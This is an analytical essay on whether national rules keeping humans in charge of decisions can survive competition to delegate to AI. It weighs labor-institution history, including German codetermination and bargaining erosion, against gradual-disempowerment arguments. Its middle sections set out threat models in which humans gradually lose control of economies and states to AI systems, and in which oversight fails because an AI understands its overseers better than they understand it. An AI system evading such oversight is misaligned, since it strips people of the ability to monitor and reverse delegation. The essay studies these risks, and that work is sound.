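In *Beneficial constraints bei offenen Grenzen* (2006), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that Streeck's beneficial constraints work only if firms cannot easily leave and outside competitors cannot easily enter the market without obeying the same rules. By this argument, open borders would weaken even useful rules.

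Suppose a training rule costs a firm $1 million a year at first and pays off only after three years. If moving production abroad costs $10 million, the firm will probably stay and learn to use its better-trained workers. If moving costs $500,000, investors who want quick returns may press it to leave. Scharpf expects that under open borders, share prices would fall and firms would dismiss skilled staff before the benefits arrived. A country can then defend a beneficial constraint only if the firms bound by that constraint expect to gain even in the short run.

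Some departures can also lead to others. East Germany's public clinics, called polyclinics, remained legal after unification, but doctors were now free to open private practices. Once some doctors left, others feared that the clinics would fail. Most of those remaining would have preferred to stay, but they left too, and the system collapsed surprisingly fast.

A country can still keep a costly rule by accepting lower wages or a weaker currency, but Scharpf's argument suggests that firms will pass the cost on to workers and the state. Investors can move their money and consumers can buy imports, while workers and the state cannot move as easily. A rule meant to shift income from owners to workers is therefore harder to keep than one whose cost workers are willing to bear.

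Scharpf thinks some national rules can survive. He suggests fitting them to groups of firms in similar positions, because a uniform rule must be weak enough that even the firm most ready to leave will stay. German metalworking kept a nearly uniform agreement, and firms that could not afford it left it or negotiated exceptions. Sweden moved to separate industry agreements, which Scharpf sees as a workable adaptation. Baccaro and Howell see much the same change as a loss of substance.

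### Whether trade caused the erosion

Scharpf limits his argument to industries that face international competition. In most rich countries, more people work in local services, which firms cannot move abroad. He notes that working conditions in German retail and the media worsened dramatically in the decade before he wrote. Newspapers cut their editorial staff and used freelancers, though no foreign rival forced them to. He blames weak unions and a state unwilling to set minimum standards.

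The German figures in *Unhinged* support his caution. Industry-wide bargaining declined almost as much in services as in manufacturing.

| Share of German workers | 1995 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Under an industry agreement, manufacturing | 80% | 50% |
| Under an industry agreement, services | 72% | 45% |
| Under no agreement, manufacturing | 12% | 37% |
| Under no agreement, services | 19% | 50% |

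Trade could still have affected services indirectly, for example by weakening the metalworkers' union, whose wage deals other unions used to follow. But if import competition were the main cause, the gap between the two sectors would probably be larger.

*Trade Exposure and the Decline in Collective Bargaining* (Baumgarten and Lehwald, 2019) directly estimates the effect of imports on collective bargaining. German imports from China and Eastern Europe rose from €42 billion in 1996 to €182 billion in 2008, adjusted for inflation, and some industries faced far more competition from them than others. Because changes in German demand might affect both imports and bargaining, the paper uses the same countries' trade with other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that originated outside Germany.

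Rising imports explained about 19% of the decline in industry-wide agreements in German manufacturing. The effect was strongest in small and medium-sized plants. Export opportunities had no effect on average. But Raess (2014) argues in *Export dependence and institutional change in wage bargaining in Germany* that dependence on exports splits an industry and drives its domestically oriented firms out of collective bargaining.

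Some of the remaining 81% also has international causes, since comparing industries cannot capture pressures that affect all of them, such as investors' freedom to move money abroad. The estimate is good evidence that import competition weakened German bargaining and that it was only one of several causes.

Cross-country studies disagree about whether there is a race to the bottom in labor standards. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, examined 135 countries over 17 years and found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the law, as one would expect if competition weakens substance before form.

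In *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) object that earlier studies did not separate the effect of falling standards from that of rising ones. Using data covering most of the world over nearly three decades, they found no evidence that countries lowered their standards after close export competitors did. They studied competition for exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for investment, so both could be right.

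Baccaro and Howell did not investigate causes in their 2011 article, though they thought international competition, mobile capital and the decline of manufacturing had all contributed. In *The neoliberal convergence of European industrial relations*, Jefferys (2019) agrees that employer discretion grew but thinks Baccaro and Howell neglect the choices of managers and of a new free-market right. The British case supports his argument, since most employers there were more timid than the government and backed its reforms only later.

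If a parliament weakens a rule because its members dislike unions, the rule's decline is weak evidence about the force of competition, since a parliament with other aims might have kept it. But economic pressure also shapes political choices, because employers who can move abroad have a stronger case when they ask for concessions. The German works councils chose to accept lower pay, but they did so under the threat of losing jobs.

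### A required human decision that becomes a signature

The labor record is therefore a weaker precedent for limits on AI than the survival of works councils suggests. But trade seems to explain only part of the erosion of labor institutions, which also weakens the case that competition must defeat such limits.

A law requiring a human decision, such as the loan law in the first section, could change as central bargaining did. Suppose a bank's loan officers each review 20 applications a day, spending 20 minutes on each. The bank then introduces an AI system that recommends decisions, and it raises each officer's load to 200 applications a day. That leaves two minutes per application, enough time to do little more than sign. The requirement might even make delegation easier, because customers and courts would see a human name on each decision. The signatures of French workplace representatives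 similarly made looser rules acceptable.

If this view is right, human review will become less effective as AI improves and competition grows, even where such laws survive. The share of recommendations that officers reject is a poor measure of this, because it should also fall if the AI makes fewer mistakes. A regulator could instead insert test applications with known errors of constant difficulty and record how many the officers catch each year. Experiments can show whether people approve AI output without checking it, but only repeated tests at working banks would show whether the problem grows under competition.

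If the catch rate falls while the law stays the same, the restraint has lost its substance. If the rate falls faster in banks with foreign rivals than in similar banks without them, that would suggest international competition is a cause. If it falls equally in both, domestic pressures such as cost-cutting are the more likely cause. A steady catch rate over many years would be evidence against the prediction.

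## The view that AI delegation faces stronger competition than labor protections did

German and Swedish labor rules weakened while trade expanded, but they survived. Some writers find little reassurance in this, because they expect firms and states to face far more pressure to delegate decisions to AI than they ever faced to drop works councils. Kulveit and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, expect people to lose influence through many ordinary decisions by firms and governments, without any AI system seizing power.

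### Why firms would delegate

The argument starts with competition between firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, suppliers and the use of resources. A firm that has people check each decision gives up some of that speed and quality, and so loses business to firms that do not.

AI is also easier to scale than human skill. It can take a bank years to find or train another good loan officer, but a bank with a good AI system can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power and retrain them all at once. Investors prefer firms that can grow like this, so a firm that relies on people may struggle to raise money even if its customers are satisfied.

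Regulation adds to the difference, because employers pay social security contributions and must obey minimum wage and safety laws, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Suppose a loan officer earns $50,000 and the bank pays another $10,000 in contributions. An AI system that does the same work for $55,000 costs more than the officer's salary, but the bank still saves $5,000 by using it.

The more a country's labor rules add to the cost of employing people, the more its employers save by delegating work to AI. This partly reverses the inference from labor to AI. Job protection slows this shift because dismissals are expensive, but a bank can stop replacing officers who retire.

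Kulveit and colleagues exaggerate in describing AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum. China has required security assessments for generative AI services since 2023, as Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But unlike payroll taxes on human workers, such rules do not add to the cost of each hour of work.

The last economic mechanism is falling investment in human skills. A student will hesitate to spend five years learning to assess business loans if she expects AI to do the job by the time she finishes, and banks will hesitate to train her. Experienced loan officers then become scarce, which gives banks another reason to use AI. The decline in investment can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A restraint on delegation prevents the decline only if students and banks expect the restraint to last.

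*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. A law requiring a human decision would not keep these teams out of the market, because each includes a person.

### Why states would delegate

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on those citizens. Elections matter, but even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, staff the police and run government offices. The paper examines three of these needs.

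A government that relies on taxes from people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If most revenue came from AI profits, that reason would weaken. The paper compares this with rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison has limits because established institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue, as in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

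Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces would remove this check, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow.

The third need is for people to write, interpret and apply the law. Officials and judges use discretion, which softens bad rules. If AI took over much of this work, the law could become so complex that citizens could not use it without AI.

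Rivalry with other states pushes governments to delegate, but Kulveit and colleagues name two motives that don't depend on it. AI administration could be cheaper and faster than human administration. It could also be easier to control, because an AI system that works as intended does not take bribes, build up a power base or object on grounds of conscience.

Officials also have personal reasons to defer. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes an official who receives a draft decision from an AI system. If she overrides the system and is wrong, she takes the blame, but if she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its reputation for reliability. Signing is therefore safer for her, and she gradually loses the practical ability to refuse even though she still has the authority to do so.

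A government might try to protect people by taxing AI and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for tax revenue.

### The argument as a set of premises

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the same reasoning to every kind of competition. He expects participants to hand more and more control to AI "because they cannot afford not to". A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers will want them too, and so will a commander whose enemy has them. The advice will usually be good, and the executive may eventually do little more than click to approve it.

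But "cannot afford" means different things for a firm and a country. The executive's firm may go bankrupt, while a country that keeps a costly rule is usually just poorer than it could have been. Extending the argument from the firm to the country requires several premises, and the labor record bears on each differently.

| Premise | What the labor record shows |
|---|---|
| 1. AI will make many important decisions better or more cheaply than people. | Nothing |
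| 2. Firms that keep people in charge of these decisions will lose business to firms that do not. | Supports it where a firm bears the cost alone |
| 3. Countries that restrain delegation will fall behind countries that do not. | Some evidence against it, from rules that cost much less |
| 4. Countries that fall behind will give up their restraints, in law or in practice. | Contradicts it as a general rule, but shows partial erosion |
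| 5. Workers and citizens will lose the power to defend the restraints. | Shows unions losing power, but not workers becoming unnecessary |
| 6. Countries will not agree on common limits in time. | Little, except that some national rules lasted without identical rules abroad |

If all six hold, no national restraint persists, and people eventually lose their influence over the economy and the state.

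The first premise is a forecast about technology. Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair description of the assumption, but AI has improved quickly so far, and the argument requires only that AI become good enough at the decisions in question, not that progress continue forever.

The labor record counts most against the fourth premise. Germany and Sweden kept much of their labor protections despite the cost, and trade seems to explain only part of what they lost. Freeman's finding that freer markets did little to raise incomes in rich countries also casts some doubt on the third premise, though he did not study anything as far-reaching as a broad limit on AI.

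Kulveit and colleagues could give up the fourth premise and keep much of their conclusion. They warn that the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence, not that every country with a restraint must repeal it.

Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one restrains delegation and grows 2% a year while the other grows 6%. After thirty years the first country's output has risen 81%, but its share of their combined output has fallen from half to 24%. Its restraint has persisted and its citizens may be content, but most of the two countries' economic activity now takes place where AI makes the decisions. The labor record can therefore support hope that a single country will keep its restraint without supporting much hope for the world as a whole.

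### Workers whom employers no longer need

Labor protections limited how employers treated workers they still needed. Employers could move a factory or bargain harder, but the work still required people, who could refuse to do it. AI may remove that need, and workers would then lose the power that helped them win the protections and keep them in force.

Suppose a bank earns $2 million a day from new loans, and its loan officers go on strike. If nobody else can approve loans, the strike costs the bank up to $2 million a day, so it has good reason to settle. If an AI system can handle 90% of the lending, that cost falls to at most $200,000 a day. The officers lose most of their bargaining power as the system improves, even if the bank never dismisses anyone.

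A law that requires an officer to decide every application would restore the threat, because the bank could not legally lend during a strike. Some professions already have this kind of power. German law requires a notary for the sale of a house, which gives notaries a steady income and a reason to defend the requirement. But the officers' power would then come from parliament rather than from the usefulness of their work. The bank could end that power by persuading parliament to change the law, and it would gain more from doing so as AI improved.

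Unions may weaken while employers still need their members. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when software sets pay and monitors performance worker by worker, it breaks up workers' common bargaining position faster than they can organize.

Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud extends the point to states in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. In his view, states that educated their people and gave them political rights built stronger armies and more productive economies, so competition between states helped spread democracy. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. If he is right, Germany and Sweden built their labor institutions when international competition rewarded states for treating their people well. The survival of those institutions would then be weak evidence of what happens when competition rewards the opposite.

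The obvious reply is that people without jobs can still vote, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. Pensioners do no paid work, yet governments in rich democracies find it hard to cut their pensions. But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and whom the state still needs. Nobody knows how safe pensions would be if almost everyone lived on them.

Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because whichever party wins will face the same competition. He also expects that if 30 or 40% of people had no work and could protest every day, governments would restrict protest to keep functioning. Wiblin points out the tension in expecting people to lose political power while they have more time than ever to cause trouble. Duvenaud answers that governments would crack down because the protests worked. That is possible,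 but a democratic government might instead give in, and many popular protections began as concessions to protest.

### How strong the competition is, and who would have to cooperate

In the online post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages and that states will have less reason to look after them. He doubts that everyone would lose power as a result, because people would still own the AI systems and the wealth they produced, and some would still hold office. He expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as that concentration, provided that AI is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably serves the people it is supposed to serve.

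Davidson asks why those few people would compete so hard that they all lost control. Few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and honest AI advisers could warn everyone where the race was heading. The leaders would also face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

A simple game shows how repetition helps sustain an agreement to limit delegation. Two countries each gain 3 a year if both limit delegation and 1 a year if neither does. If one breaks the agreement, it gains 5 that year, but then neither trusts the other and both gain 1 a year. The cheater is therefore 2 better off in the first year and 2 worse off in every later year. A country benefits from cheating only if it values next year's gains at less than half of this year's, or if it expects a single year's lead to decide the contest permanently.

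Davidson's critics have two good answers. One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on Davidson's post, points out that no way of dividing the gains from cooperation is clearly correct. The country that is ahead will want a limit that preserves its lead, while the country behind will want to catch up first. They may fail to agree even though both would prefer almost any agreement to none. Davidson gives the second answer when arguing the opposing side. Each country would need to inspect the other's AI systems to check that the other was keeping the agreement, and neither would let a rival's inspectors, human or AI, see its secrets.

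The number of countries that must join an agreement also depends on what it limits. A few governments could agree to slow the development of new models, since few companies build the most advanced ones, but delegation happens in every bank, hospital and ministry that uses a model. A parliament can bind all the banks in its country, just as it can bind all employers with a labor law. An international limit on delegating loan decisions, however, would need the consent of every country whose banks compete for the same customers.

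To avoid this difficulty, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used for AI, enforced partly through the specialized chips that only a handful of companies make. He also thinks a race can end once the racers see that nobody can win it. In his account, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals after they realized that even an unanswered attack would be disastrous for the attacker. For AI, governments would have to believe that winning the race was as bad as losing it, and many do not.

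### Whether delegation would be a loss

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep these decisions. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from AI that is aligned and more capable. Citizens who agree with him will pay little to keep human loan officers. A restraint on delegation could then disappear even without foreign competition, because its supporters changed their minds.

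In the comments on the post, Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved toward dictatorship. He notes that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say over them. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and a later revolt overthrew James II. The history of the monarchy therefore fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

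Democracies hand important decisions to bodies that voters cannot directly control, such as central banks and constitutional courts. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works because legislatures can monitor these bodies and take the power back. If an AI system understood the legislature far better than the legislature understood the AI, monitoring would fail. This is a better objection to Davidson than the claim that delegation is always a loss, because it allows delegation that people can still check and undo.

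*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts delegation as permanent disempowerment only if people lose their influence and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Davidson thinks they would regain it, because a gradual process leaves time to notice and respond to problems. The partial recovery of Swedish central bargaining after its near-collapse gives his view some support.

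Swedish unions could rebuild because employers still needed their members and their negotiators still knew how to bargain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how AI delegation could erode a society's ability to rebuild in this way. Institutions that treat human judgment as a costly delay use less of it, their people get worse at judging, and further delegation then looks more sensible. A country that wanted to be able to reverse delegation later would have to keep training and employing people to make decisions, and a restraint on delegation already does much of that.

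### Whether dropping safeguards brings an advantage

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the *Regulation Sacrifice*, the belief that countries gain by abandoning limits on AI. Its supporters want to win the AI race first and deal with the risks afterward. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, safeguards slow development substantially, and getting ahead makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions, the last on military and security grounds.

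On the first point, he cites a public ranking in which users compare chatbots. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China. Ideas spread through published models and researchers who change jobs, and later developers can often match a result at a fraction of the original cost.

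These figures compare two countries that were both racing, so they do not show how far a country would fall behind if it slowed down alone, though the low cost of catching up suggests that it could recover. Restricting delegation also differs from slowing down, because a country that reserves loan decisions for people can still buy the latest models and use them for other work. The rapid spread of AI would help such a country lift the restriction later, but it would also let banks everywhere else delegate at once.

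Abiri argues that safeguards need not slow firms much. He cites a British program that lets financial firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorization by 40%. He concedes that bad rules are expensive and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform passed after the financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. His successful cases mostly involve tests and approvals that a firm completes before it sells a product. A rule that keeps people in charge of decisions applies to every decision for as long as the rule lasts, so quick approvals are weak evidence of how much such a rule would burden firms.

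Abiri's history of the AI race also supports his opponents, at least in their prediction that competition will weaken limits on AI. In 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safeguards as a threat to American leadership, and the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though it was never enacted. Chinese regulators dropped a licensing requirement from their draft rules in 2023, which Abiri connects to the same rivalry. If governments repeal limits because they believe rivals will otherwise win, the limits disappear even if the belief is false. Abiri's argument could prevent this only by persuading those governments. A parliament deciding whether to keep human loan officers would also want to know how delegation itself helps or harms a country, which evidence about safety tests does not show.

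## Whether labor protections paid for themselves

Works councils and secure jobs may earn back part of their cost, because workers who have a say and expect to stay can be more productive. If labor rules survived trade competition for that reason, their survival is weak evidence that people will keep making decisions AI could make, since keeping a person in that role may add nothing. Economists have tested the claim about labor most carefully for codetermination.

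### The prediction that workers would eat up the firm

The bleakest forecast came from Jensen and Meckling's *Rights and Production Functions* (1979). They expected workers with a say in management to begin "eating it up", turning the firm's assets into benefits for themselves (quoted in Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). Investors would then refuse to supply capital, and the whole country would end up with less capital, more unemployment and lower incomes.

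Part of this fear rests on the *hold-up problem*. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, would resell for $40,000 once installed, and will produce $120,000 of output before it wears out. A firm that keeps all the output makes $20,000, so it buys the machine. But once the machine is installed, workers can bargain over the $80,000 difference between its output and its resale value. If they win 30% of that, or $24,000, the firm is left with $96,000, which is $4,000 less than it paid, so a firm that expects this doesn't buy the machine.

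In the model that Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, use, a firm invests only if the machine produces at least

c + (c − r) × s / (1 − s),

where c is the purchase price, r the resale price and s the workers' share. In this example, the machine would have to produce about $126,000. If codetermination increases s, firms should invest less, and wages could fall even though workers have become better at bargaining.

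Supporters of codetermination expect it to raise output, because workers who trust the firm share more information and learn more of the skills it needs. Jensen and Meckling objected that, if so, firms would adopt codetermination without a law. But employers may prefer a large share of a small total to a smaller share of a larger one, as Wright argued about constraints in general, so the objection does not settle whether codetermination raises output.

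### Board seats in Germany

Comparing firms with and without worker directors is misleading. Norwegian firms with worker directors pay more, for example, but mainly because they tend to be larger and unionized. The better studies use changes in the law that affected some firms but not other, similar ones.

German stock corporations have a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and often has to approve large investments. Until August 1994, workers elected a third of this board in nearly all stock corporations, whatever their size. Parliament then ended the requirement for new corporations with up to 500 employees, but it still applies to those founded earlier.

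Jäger and colleagues compared corporations founded up to two years before the reform with those founded up to two years after it. They made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, to check that a firm's age did not explain the results.

Worker directors raised pay by an estimated 0.4% to 2.3%, and the data rule out an effect above about 4% after accounting for differences between workers. For comparison, American union members typically earn 10–20% more than other workers. Employees of firms with worker directors also did not receive a larger share of productivity gains.

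Firms with worker directors had more capital per worker. The estimated increases exceed 50%, but they are so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. Even so, the collapse in investment that Jensen and Meckling predicted looks unlikely. Worker directors may care more than shareholders about the firm's long-term future. Or they may help managers build a bigger company at the owners' expense, though the researchers found no effect on profitability.

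More than nine-tenths of these corporations had 500 or fewer employees. The 1994 reform provides no evidence about the stronger rule for German firms with more than 2,000 employees, where workers elect half the supervisory board and the chair, who usually represents the shareholders, breaks ties.

### Board seats and advisory councils in Finland and France

Finland introduced a milder form of codetermination in 1991, for firms with at least 150 employees. Each firm could negotiate the details with its workers, and most set up an advisory council. If the two sides could not agree, workers received a fifth of the seats on whichever board or management group the firm chose. Their representatives had no say in choosing managers or setting wages, so the law let workers express their views but gave them little power.

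Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms that had 150–250 employees before the reform with firms that had 50–149. In their preferred estimate, output per worker rose by 6.7%. The share of workers who left employment each year fell by about 2 percentage points, from 15.5%. Pay rose by perhaps 2%, and workers were about as likely as before to move to another employer.

The productivity gain could be from about 1% to 13%. Only about half the affected firms introduced representation because of the law, so if the whole gain came from them, their output per worker rose by around 13%. That seems large for an advisory council, and the true effect is probably toward the lower end. Finland was also in a deep recession for much of the period, when workers may have been more willing to cooperate to save their jobs.

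A second Finnish reform, in 2008, gave workers in firms with 20–29 employees the right to shop-floor representatives, whom managers had to inform and consult. It had almost no effect on productivity or pay.

French labor relations are much more hostile than those in Germany or Finland, so France helps show whether codetermination is harmless only where workers and employers already get along. A 2015 law required private firms with at least 1,000 employees to give workers one or two board seats. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) compared firms just above and below that size and found no harm to productivity, profits or investment. Firms with worker directors also used somewhat fewer temporary contracts. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that an earlier law, which covered only the largest French firms, also had no significant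 effect on performance. It found that worker directors had limited access to the committees where boards do much of their work.

| Reform | Effect on output per worker | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1994 (board seats) | +2% to +8% | 11–12 |
| Finland, 1991 (board seats or councils) | +4% to +7% | 3–4 |
| Finland, 2008 (shop-floor representatives) | +0.2% to +0.3% | 1–2 |
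| France, 2015 (board seats) | +3% to +9% | 3–9 |

The ranges cover different versions of each calculation. As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Only the estimate for the 1991 Finnish reform exceeds that threshold, and only in some versions. The German figures are too imprecise to exclude even a 15% loss of productivity, so the evidence that German board seats are harmless comes more from investment and employers' behavior than from output.

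Jäger and Schoefer suggest that codetermination may raise productivity most when it improves information exchange without giving workers much authority. If so, the Finnish gain is a poor precedent for AI. Limits on delegation to AI are meant to keep authority with people, but a firm can ask its employees for information and still let AI decide.

### Effects on whole countries

Comparisons between firms can miss effects on the whole economy. If investors avoided Germany altogether because of codetermination, every German firm would suffer, and comparing German firms with each other would not reveal the harm. This limitation matters because the inference to AI is about countries.

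In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021) studied ten codetermination reforms since 1960, using data on fourteen European democracies. They compared each reforming country with a weighted mix of countries that had similar growth, wages and investment before the reform and had no reform of their own around that time. They followed the reforming country and the mix for ten years.

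Research on codetermination reforms found no significant effect on investment or on the growth of wages, productivity or income per person. The two reforms closest to introducing codetermination from scratch, in Finland in 1978 and the Netherlands in 1979, did not have larger effects than the others.

This is good evidence against the economic disaster that Jensen and Meckling predicted, but not against a modest cost. With so few reforms, the researchers could not have detected a loss of 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, which would leave a country about 6% poorer after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Many governments also passed these reforms during a crisis, together with other changes, and most of the reforms extended existing arrangements.

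### Why the effects are so small

An effect near zero can mean that large costs and benefits cancel out, or that both were small. The second explanation is more likely for board seats, because worker directors rarely change what a firm does.

Shareholders can nearly always outvote worker representatives on boards. Fewer than 5% of these representatives in Finland think they can affect strategic decisions, and 15% think they can affect wages. Swedish managing directors describe worker directors as completely inactive in discussions of strategy. Many European managers also involve workers without being legally required to. In a 2013 survey, about half of managers in firms without formal representation said that workers had been involved in the firm's latest major decision. In firms with formal representation, 60% of managers said that the representatives had been involved.

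Employers' behavior also suggests that the cost is low. A Finnish firm with 152 employees could have escaped the 1991 law by shedding three. If many firms thought the law was expensive, there would be unusually many firms with just under 150 employees. Harju and colleagues found no such crowding, and other researchers found none at the thresholds in Norway and Germany, including the German threshold of 2,000 employees, where workers' share of board seats rises from a third to a half. However, one study found that German firms above that threshold had lower stock market values, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of crowding.

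In one survey, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing the minority seats, although employers' associations officially wanted to end the requirement. But when Harju and colleagues asked Finnish workers why they had not used their right to representation, the most common answer was that their employer opposed it.

### Job security, training and productivity

Employment protection affects employers more directly than a few board seats do, so both its costs and its benefits could be larger. The main argument that it raises productivity is about training.

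Suppose a firm spends $6,000 teaching a new worker skills that raise her output by $4,000 a year and her pay by $2,000. The firm keeps the other $2,000, so it recovers its money only if she stays for three years. If a dismissal law makes the firm keep her through a slump, the firm has more reason to make her productive, although she can still quit. She also has more reason to learn the firm-specific skills that Hall and Soskice describe. Jäger and colleagues suggest that job protection may also support codetermination by helping workers and managers build trust.

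The same law can also lower productivity. A firm may keep workers in jobs that are no longer useful, or avoid hiring because a mistake would be expensive to undo. This reluctance to hire hurts new firms with uncertain prospects most, because they cannot know how many workers they will need.

French size thresholds provide some evidence of these costs. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied a threshold at which several labor rules begin to apply at once, including the duty to have a works council. They found that firms crowded below it and that the rules did economic harm. According to Harju and colleagues, Garicano and his coauthors attribute the harm mainly to the rules on dismissal, not the works councils. The same test therefore shows a cost for a package of rules that includes strict job protection, but no sign of one for board seats.

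Some dismissal rules cost less. Since 2002, French firms with at least 1,000 employees have had to offer 4 to 12 months of leave, with training and help finding a job, to workers they dismiss in groups. Mina and colleagues found no sign that firms stayed below 1,000 employees to avoid the board seats. A very expensive dismissal rule at the same threshold should also have kept firms below it, so this one probably costs firms less than the rules at the other threshold. Large firms may find such rules easier to bear than small firms do.

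None of these studies isolates the effect on training, which probably also depends on a country's other institutions. Freeman notes that when Spain allowed temporary contracts, firms used them for new workers, while a similar law in Germany did not stop firms from hiring apprentices for permanent jobs. He finds only mixed evidence that labor institutions affect employment and unemployment. Strict job protection probably has some net cost, though nobody has established its size for a whole country.

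### Cheap rules and rules that people paid for

Minority board seats survived without large benefits, which weakens the claim that a restraint on delegation must fail because it adds no output. But they probably survived because they cost so little that citizens did not have to value them highly. A restraint on AI would also have to cost little to last in the same way.

Labor protections can be repealed even when they cost little. The German parliament ended workers' board seats for new, smaller corporations in a last-minute political compromise, although later research found no sign that the seats had done harm.

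German works councils fit this reading less well because they have real power. They share in decisions about working hours and monitoring, and an employer who wants to override their objection to a dismissal may have to go to court. Recent studies mostly find that firms with works councils are more productive and more profitable than other firms, and an earlier study found that they invest no less. These studies cannot rule out that better-run firms are more likely to have councils. The link with productivity appears only in German-owned firms, so it may depend on managers who are used to working with a council. Works councils could be a beneficial constraint in Streeck's sense, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that board seats do little.

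The German government did not defend works councils mainly as a way to raise output. When critics said in 2001 that extending the councils' rights would be expensive, it replied that "Democracy is not cost neutral." If German voters agreed, the councils may have survived because people were willing to pay for them.

The idea that labor protections lasted because they cost employers little fits strict job protection and industry-wide pay agreements worst, because both stop employers from doing things they would otherwise do. The countries with the strictest job protection loosened it in the 1990s, and many German firms left their industry agreements. This weakening is roughly what one would expect if competition wears down expensive rules and leaves cheap ones alone, though unions' loss of power would produce much the same pattern. Sweden kept its wide bargaining coverage, so a rule that limits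 employers can last where enough people want it and can defend it.

Board seats were cheap partly because worker directors seldom changed a decision. A restraint on delegation to AI would fail its purpose if it were cheap for the same reason. It could still be cheap if people decide about as well as the AI does, or if the law covers only a few decisions where speed matters little. A country could probably afford to have people decide every criminal sentence, even if AI could do it faster. Requiring people to decide every loan, purchase and delivery route would cost far more, and the requirement's survival would depend much more on whether human judgment brought some benefit in return.

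## Whether keeping humans in charge of decisions brings benefits that offset its cost

If people improve the decisions they make or approve, that benefit partly offsets the drawbacks of restricting delegation to AI. Most of the hundreds of experiments on people working with AI compare them with people working without it. A parliament considering a restriction needs to compare people working with AI to AI alone, because the law would forbid AI from deciding alone.

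### People with AI compared with AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports the results in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

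People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

The last figure matters most here. A bank has little reason to hand loan decisions to a system that is worse at them than its officers, so a law against it would change little. Such a law would have the most effect where AI is better, which is also where people lowered performance in these experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as such a law would require.

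One experiment kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) made the same comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. As of October 2026, it covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed work,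 so most of the AI models in it are probably older than those now in use. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

### Whether feedback, expertise or better sorting helps

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session and never found out which were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

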